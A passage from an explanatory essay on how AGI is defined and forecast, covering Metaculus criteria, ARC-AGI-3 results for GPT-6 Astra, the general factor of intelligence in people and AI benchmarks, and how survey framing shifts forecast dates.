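- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which ask what a word such as "it" refers to in an ambiguous sentence;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
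- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so developers can't just combine four separate programs. Metaculus accepts either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

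In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, claimed that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But the question requires one system to meet them all, and he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. GPT-4.5's pass may not be good enough either, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly chatted with it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest criterion because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the machine fail.

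Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) sets a stricter test. According to the copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, average at least 90 percent on exam questions from many subjects, and score at least 90 percent on interview-level programming problems, counting only the first attempt.

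Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes his working notes, thinks a system that met Metaculus' strong AGI criteria would be a weak superintelligence, not just AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market, put the chance that the criteria would prove too weak at 76 percent. Metaculus can score forecasts of the date without deciding which of these views is right.

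### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to test how well a system learns something new. No system beat the first set, released in 2019, until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent using an enormous amount of computation. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a harder set in 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, and the best score by a leading model at its release was 0.50 percent.

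ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to try things out, infer the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The test takes account of how many actions a player needs, because a system that learns efficiently shouldn't need many.

In September 2026 OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, or harness, and 99.9 percent in a harness using features that OpenAI designed for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With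 reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 percent in the standard harness and 96.7 percent in OpenAI's.

Either figure is defensible. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But a person playing the games doesn't lose their train of thought between moves, so OpenAI's harness is arguably closer to the human conditions. If someone had bet in March that AI would reach 90 percent by the end of September, the result would have depended on which harness was used, even though the benchmark reports scores to a tenth of a percent.

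With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By that standard, this result is more impressive than a high exam score, but ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI.

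### Where the verdicts on GPT-6 Astra part

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence or definition. Whether AGI has arrived depends on which published definition is used.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | The games don't show whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work. |
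| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Arguable | Astra learned new games in fewer actions than the median player, but the verdict depends on which other tasks count. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | If Astra earns nothing for storing long-term memories, it can't score above 90 percent. |
| Metaculus, easier question | Not shown | One system has to meet all four criteria. |
| Metaculus, harder question | Not shown | The system has to build the model car. |

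DeepMind's definition is the most favourable to Astra, but "Competent" requires a comparison with skilled adults, and ARC Prize tested ordinary members of the public. Astra's result under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because nobody appears to have published a score for it. Astra does take notes in the ARC games, but they apply only to the game in progress and don't show that it can use what it learned on an earlier day. Its skill at unfamiliar games suggests that it may be able to meet Metaculus's Atari criterion, although *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time and ARC's games wait for the player to move.

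Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges Astra by criteria that Forrester published in August 2025, and concludes that Astra meets them. Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down first. But its lowest stage of AGI only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hardly "general". Forrester also counts the software tools that Astra wrote during the games as evidence of tool-building. Astra wrote those tools in a third harness, where it could run code, and neither the 62.7 percent nor the 99.9 percent figure comes from that harness.

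Similar disputes arose over earlier models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd rejected the claim that GPT-5.3 was AGI, because the models of the time were superhuman at some mental tasks but worse than almost everyone at others. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. He found that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported it only under definitions based on task performance. He could not judge it under the economic definition without data on how far machines replace workers. He did the scoring alone and acknowledges that others need to repeat it.

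Aguilera Briones argues that the definitions measure different quantities, so better machines won't necessarily end the disagreement. This is true of machines like Astra, whose abilities are uneven. But a machine that did nearly every job better than people, remembered what it learned and could build the Ferrari would pass every test in the table. The tests' results differ most for earlier machines, so a forecaster who doesn't specify a definition could be wrong by the entire time between the first machine to pass any of the tests and the first to pass them all.

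### Moving goalposts

Scientific American's article argues that people have continually moved the target for machine intelligence, and Metaculus offers an example. Its easier question originally asked about "Artificial General Intelligence" and described the four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. Metaculus kept the test but gave the question a weaker title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). Forrester makes the same complaint about Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. In the argument over Astra, Marcus turned to ten requirements from a bet of his, and Forrester thinks several of them look more like superintelligence.

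ARC Prize has a good defence against this charge. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do, so they never covered all of ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

It can also be reasonable to change one's mind about a test after a machine passes it. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it in 1997 but could only play chess, so it was more sensible to conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence than to call Deep Blue AGI.

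How much a pass should count depends on how easily a system without general intelligence could manage it. Suppose someone gives a new model a 10 percent chance of having general intelligence, and is sure that any model that has it would pass. If half of the models without it would pass too, a pass raises the chance to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 percent

If only one in twenty of them would pass, the chance rises to 69 percent. People who dismiss a test after a machine has passed it are in effect switching from the second assumption to the first. They may be right, as they were about chess, but they need a reason other than the fact that a machine passed.

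In Astra's case they have part of one. Developers work hard to do well on famous tests, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release, meaning that top scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. With OpenAI's harness, ARC-AGI-3 reached saturation in six months. But ARC Prize based these scores on a semi-private set of games that are not public, and Astra had to work out their rules as it played, so the result is harder to dismiss than a high score on published exam questions.

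In 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a fair standard, but it doesn't give forecasters a clear date, because a failure to devise such a task might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas. ARC Prize may also soon abandon this standard. For its next tests, it is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), neither of which ordinary people find easy. Failing such a test would not show that a model lacks an ability most people have, so the complaint about moving goalposts would be justified.

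Short tests are more informative about people than about machines. An employer who gives applicants a reasoning test learns something about how they would do at tasks that aren't on it, because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Deep Blue's skill at chess predicted nothing about its other abilities. Unless machines' abilities are correlated in a similar way to people's, a test of AGI would have to include nearly everything that people can do.

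## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

A forecast of "human-level" AI relies on the assumption that people and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, with machines rising towards the human level. Such a scale makes most sense if abilities are correlated, as they tend to be in people. If they aren't correlated in machines, a machine could be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and nobody could say what its overall level was without first deciding which abilities count for more.

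### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Those good at Classics were often good at mathematics, and even at telling musical notes apart. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, lay behind all these abilities.

Spearman's method grew into factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for many scores. A close relative called principal component analysis is easier to follow. A researcher first rescales every test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which gives ten tests a total variance of 10. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so that nobody can inflate the sum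 by choosing bigger weights. This sum is the first component. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the best weights are all equal, and the first component's share of the total variance is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair among ten tests has a correlation of 0.4, the general factor, g, explains 46 percent of the variance in scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would explain 10 percent, the same as any single test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical figure for people. Krakauer adds that when psychologists extract g from quite different sets of tests, the results correlate above 0.95, so g doesn't depend much on which tests they use. The factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

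The correlations could have more than one cause. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that g could appear even if nobody had any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests would account for 55 percent of the variance, which is well within the range for real people. Another theory is that separate abilities help one another grow, as when a child with a large vocabulary learns more from a science lesson.

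Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) conclude in *Unsocial Intelligence* that factor analysis can show a common cause to be possible but can't rule out the alternatives. One can still use g as shorthand for the correlations without claiming that it is a thing in the brain.

### The same method applied to AI models

Researchers have since treated AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together for about 97 percent. Krakauer cites a larger 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac and adds his own analysis of models released through 2025. *A Neuropsychologically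 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) does the same with scores from a public comparison site.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looks for components in the data behind the index.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance on the first component or factor |
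|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |

The figures in the last column differ partly because using fewer tests gives a higher share. At a correlation of 0.4, five tests give 52 percent and ten give 46 percent. Epoch AI's benchmarks are also more varied, and include watching videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. Even so, most of these figures are higher than the usual figure for people.

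In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for two of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a programming benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

### Why AI scores rise together

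Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet tend to read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Release dates can similarly produce correlations between AI benchmarks. Models from 2019 are bad at nearly everything by the standards of 2025, so scores on any two benchmarks that include models from both years will be correlated, even if the benchmarks measure different abilities.

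Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a trend by release date to each benchmark's scores and measuring how far each model was above or below it. The average correlation among his five benchmarks was then 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. So release dates explain some, but far from all, of the general factor.

Models released in the same month still differ in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of openly available models on 19 tasks, such as following a chain of logical steps or spotting sarcasm. The dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared, and he argues that it is mostly a stand-in for size. But when he controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If the factor were only size, the correlation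 should have fallen to about zero. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the amount and quality of the training text, which he didn't control for.

When Kearns modeled the scores with size taken into account, the dominant factor split into two of similar importance. This supports his view less than it seems to, because the factor split in nearly the same way when he left size out and only changed how he scaled the scores.

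Training data could also explain why benchmark scores rise together. Companies train their models on much the same internet text, and a company that adds more mathematics, code and science to the next model's training data will raise all three scores at once, even if the skills are unrelated. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only improve that ability. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want them all.

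Epoch AI sees what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. High-scoring models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but worse at video and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. This fits what Anthropic was trying to build at the time, but the component was only borderline statistically significant.

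Krakauer thinks the general factor is already breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance was 92 percent among models released in the year to March 2024 and 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. But he admits that the later group's four models are too few to confirm anything.

His other evidence is weaker than it looks. After he removed the general factor from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of hidden specialisation. But removing the factor is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders then have to add up to about zero, so they can't all rise together, and their average correlation will be close to −1/4 whether or not the models have specialised.

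None of these analyses can detect an ability that every model lacks. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores and the test drops out of the analysis. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, one of the ten domains listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. A general factor could account for all of the variance on today's benchmarks even if no model could remember a conversation from the day before.

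### AI as strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that all intelligent beings can be ranked from less to more intelligent. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. But they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the countless goals and environments.

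They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failings in ways that people don't. A system may outperform everyone at one task, then make an error at the next that hardly any person would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute the obvious objection that a machine going from below human level to above it must pass human level somewhere, just as climbers on different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarters mark. They answer that intelligence, unlike such a mountain, has no well-defined summit and so no three-quarters mark.

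Whether a machine is above human level can depend on how its abilities are weighted. Suppose the average adult scores 100 on each of three abilities, and a machine scores 180 in mathematics, 120 in writing and 30 in handling objects. If the three count equally, the machine's average is 110, which is above human level. If handling objects counts for half and the others for a quarter each, its average is 90, which is below.

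An IQ test would not settle the question either. Language models can score above the human average on such tests, but a short test predicts a machine's other abilities less reliably than it predicts a person's.

This is a convincing case against a single true scale, but some comparisons don't need one. If the machine's score for handling objects rose from 30 to 101, it would beat the average adult at all three abilities and so rank higher however they were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains. This is less convincing, because although a different design is a good reason to expect different weaknesses, a machine could still be better than a person even at its weakest ability.

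Chilson and Schwitzgebel's advice about evidence is sound whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. One bizarre error doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't show that people lack it, and one high score doesn't show that a system has it.

### Values and essentially contested concepts

Someone has to choose the weights, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what that person values. They call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that the word, like "healthy", both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so people who value different things will define intelligence and AGI differently.

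OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which leaves out a parent looking after a child at home. DeepMind's levels of AGI leave out physical tasks, while Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Gubrud's 1997 definition, which requires an AGI to be usable in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations".

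Values don't explain every difference. Chollet and OpenAI disagree partly about whether a machine trained on vast amounts of data can cope with work that is new to it, and an experiment could help settle that factual question. A thick concept doesn't rule out forecasts either. People disagree about what health is, but epidemiologists can still predict how many people will have diabetes in ten years because they have agreed on a blood test for it.

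Aguilera Briones makes a stronger claim, using an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1955) describes concepts whose proper use people will dispute endlessly, even though none of them is confused. According to *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026), a vague concept can be fixed by greater precision and a confused one by analysis, but imposing a single definition on an essentially contested concept only impoverishes it.

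An essentially contested concept, in Gallie's sense, must refer to something people value, have several parts that people can reasonably weigh differently, and stay open to revision. People who use it differently must also know that others dispute their use, and each must claim to be true to the same original example. Gallie's best-known case is democracy. One person may care most about free elections, another about equality and a third about how far citizens take part in decisions, and all three use the word correctly.

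AGI meets several of these conditions, and Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that it meets them all. He leaves open whether the rivals share an original example, though the human mind is an obvious candidate, since hardly anyone denies that people have general intelligence. He predicts from this partial fit that better evidence about what machines can do won't be enough to end the dispute.

So far he seems to be right. Four researchers argued in *Nature* that current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, while others have concluded the opposite about much the same systems. But part of the disagreement over AGI comes from vague terms, and more precise ones do resolve that part. For example, Metaculus's users can agree on whether a machine has built the model Ferrari even if they disagree about what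 intelligence is.

### Handaxes and nuclear reactors

The philosopher Shannon Vallor goes further than any of these critics. In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. In her view, the term refers to nothing real, and other concepts can explain everything it was meant to explain.

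*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the best reason to think the word "intelligence" does refer to something. Human brains evolved while our ancestors were chipping handaxes, so natural selection never favoured the ability to build nuclear reactors. Yet more or less the same genes gave Fermi and his team the brains to build one. Bees have brains specialised for hives and can't build dams. If every human skill needed its own specialised machinery, people would have had to evolve a reactor-building area in the brain first. Neuroscientists have found no such area, which suggests that one underlying capacity serves for many tasks.

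Reading supports the argument. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people never learned to read, so the brain can hardly have evolved for it. Yet nearly any child can learn to read, by using part of the visual system for a new purpose.

But the handaxe argument concerns a capacity that people share, while Spearman's g concerns the differences between them, so the argument doesn't show that intelligence is a single quantity. Every runner needs lungs, but all of them have two, so the number of lungs doesn't explain who wins. Similarly, everyone might have the capacity that handaxes and reactors both require, even if g turned out to be a statistical by-product of the kind Thomson described.

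People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a nuclear reactor, and the main change in that time was in the stock of knowledge they could draw on. The common capacity behind handaxes and reactors may therefore be largely an ability to learn from other people, which itself combines language, memory, imitation and perhaps much else.

The argument gives some reason to hope that a theory of human intelligence can be found, and If Anyone Builds It uses it for that purpose. It is less informative about machines. The same essay allows that a language model may get its abilities from a great many separate mechanisms with no short description. If so, it could match people at one task after another without having whatever underlies human intelligence.

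### What each answer means for the question "when?"

If one ability drives all the others, a forecaster can treat AGI as a single event. Suppose that AGI requires 20 abilities, and that each has a 90 percent chance of reaching human level by 2035. If they all depend on one underlying ability and arrive together, the chance that AGI will be here by then is also 90 percent. If they are independent, it is

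0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent

The true figure probably lies somewhere in between, because even unrelated abilities depend on the same supply of money and chips. In Epoch AI's contingent world, machines would keep improving at most things as long as developers could pay for the training data and computation, but a forecaster would have to predict each ability separately, and the overall date would depend on the slowest one.

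Even if intelligence is a single quantity, a forecaster would need to know where people fall on the scale. Epoch AI sets its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum, but these scores don't show what a person would score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the size of a step on the index depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind it. The same is true of IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The number of points left to human level on Epoch's index would therefore depend partly on the model's assumptions.

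If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, machines may never go through a stage of being roughly level with people. They could go from being worse at many things to being better at nearly everything without ever having a human-like mix of abilities. Someone waiting for a machine that resembled a person might miss the change. Forecasters could still usefully ask when machines will do better than people on a given list of tasks overall, or on every task in it.

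Values make the choice of list a matter of dispute, and the dispute matters more now than it used to. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) argues that "AGI" no longer works even as a way of pointing in a rough direction, because current systems satisfy some people's idea of it and fall short of others'. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and that people would probably not agree even on the year, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

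Historians have the same difficulty deciding when Britain became a democracy. Parliament extended the vote to more men in 1832, to nearly all men and many women in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. Which date counts depends on what one thinks democracy is, and historical records can't settle that. But anyone in 1900 could have forecast when women would vote on the same terms as men, and by 1928 everyone could have seen how many years off the forecast was.

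## How far forecast dates move with the definition

A stricter definition of AGI should be met later, and a small change in wording can move the forecast date by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey conducted at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answer was that machines could at that time take over 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid to do. The median forecasts gave machines an even chance of being able to do 90 percent of these tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50. Getting from 90 to 99 percent would therefore take as long as getting from 21.5 to 90. Someone who accepted these figures would expect AGI around 2043 using the 90 percent threshold, or around 2068 using the 99 percent threshold.

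These respondents gave the harder target a later date, as they should, but AI researchers in the best-known series of surveys on the subject have repeatedly expected the harder target to be reached first.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone whose address they could find and offered $50 to take part. They described the survey only vaguely, so that its subject would not affect who replied. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. A journal published the results in 2025.

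To keep the questionnaire short, Grace and colleagues put many questions to only a random subset of respondents. One group gave 1,714 usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another gave 774 about the full automation of labour, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

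Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50 percent, which was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In the previous round, fourteen months earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164, so they had moved 13 and 48 years earlier. The new round covered six venues instead of two, but the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift, because researchers from the original two answered much like the rest.

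The year 2047 is when the averaged curve reaches 50 percent, not the middle researcher's answer, though people often call it the median estimate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement. Averaging gives a lot of influence to people who expect a very long wait. Suppose 30 percent of respondents believe that machines will never take over every occupation. They assign zero probability to every date, so the average can't reach 50 percent until the other 70 percent of respondents assign an average probability of about 71 percent. If people say "never" more often about occupations than about tasks, averaging will make the gap between the two dates wider than the gap between the middle researchers' answers to the two questions.

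The dates are much closer at the early end. The average curve reached a 10 percent probability in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 10 years instead of 69.

AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, conducted a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows the 50 percent dates from all four rounds.

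| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

### A gap in the wrong direction

On the natural reading of these definitions, the full automation of labour is the easier target. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. The forecasts put it 69 years later, and the difference between the definitions, read this way, can't explain that gap.

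The two dates came from different groups, so no respondent necessarily gave contradictory answers. But Grace and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups are very unlikely to have held such different views beforehand, and most of the difference must have come from the questions. The difference appeared in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, describes the two questions as logically similar.

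Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if a great many researchers expected science to stall for decades. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Some may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and instead estimated when employers would replace people.

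The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by scientific ones. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

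Other answers in the survey also fit together badly. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics within 27 years, which is three years later than their date for HLMI. This is odd but not a strict contradiction, since HLMI only has to beat human workers, who may also be unable to solve some of those problems. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI also moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of only one year.

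The 69-year gap therefore can't measure how much harder one target is than the other. Some of it may reflect real differences in what people took the words to mean, but much of it probably comes from how the questions led them to think.

### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues also tested the effect of framing. For every question about dates, they asked half the respondents to name the years by which they would give the event a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. They asked the other half how likely the event was to happen within fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years.

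Forecasts reached 50 percent in 2040, after 17 years, when people were asked to name a year, and in 2057, after 34 years, when they were asked to name a probability. The definition was the same, and people were randomly assigned to one version of the question. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within a single definition at ten to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here.

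One possible reason is that people without firm views avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who hasn't thought much about it may say 30 percent for a date 40 years away, and the fitted curve will put the 50 percent date later still. The same person, asked for a year, has to name one and may choose an earlier one. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The 2047 date combines the two and would have been different if they had asked everyone the same way.

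Framing can have far larger effects on people with less training. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but their answers about HLMI suggest that framing affects them too.

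### Recent forecasts and what they predict

The newest forecasts cover an even wider range of dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus has a separate list of tests for each of its two questions about general AI.

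| Forecast | When people made it | What has to happen | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
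| AI Impacts survey, full automation of labour | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The condition attached to 2050 is easy to overlook. The experts were forecasting when most members of their panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that it does. Combining the two figures gives roughly

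0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent

as the chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional 50 percent date must be later, at the point where the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent. (This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.) A panel may also take some time to agree, so the experts could expect the machine itself to exist earlier.

Forecasts of what a panel will say are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the same panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that experts saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out that the panel had been predicting what its members would say about progress, and the institute later corrected its account.

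Stricter definitions don't always have later dates in the table. HLMI looks like a harder target than the institute's AGI because it includes physical work, but its date is eight years earlier. Researchers also gave that date in 2024, when most forecasts were later than they are now, so differences between the respondents must matter as well. AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 researchers in its 2024 survey, which had a response rate of 10 percent. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes that people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled from.

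The two Metaculus dates are only about four years apart, although the harder question requires a robot that can build a model Ferrari. Both questions are on the same site and have exact criteria, but Sarma and colleagues argue that a target narrow enough to check is usually easier to reach. The exact criteria therefore probably make Metaculus's dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

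Metaculus's forecasts have also changed a great deal without a change of definition. Sarma and colleagues report that its date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires knowing when people made them. The 2042 date for HLMI appeared in September 2026, but it was based on answers that were already 21 months old.

Using the same name for different targets makes such comparisons harder. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an older survey of 170 people by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who also asked about HLMI. They defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. Even specialists confuse the two definitions; when Sarma and colleagues discuss the 69-year gap in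 the 2023 survey, they attribute Müller and Bostrom's definition to Grace and colleagues.

### Capability, deployment and social transformation

Some forecasters who seem to disagree are predicting different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The first is capability, which begins when some AI system can do a task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that capability in widely available products or in their ordinary work. Social transformation begins when the effects on jobs, productivity or national security become large enough to measure.

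A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But asking a chatbot for a recipe is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one, so the number of users is weak evidence of how soon AI will have a major effect on employment.

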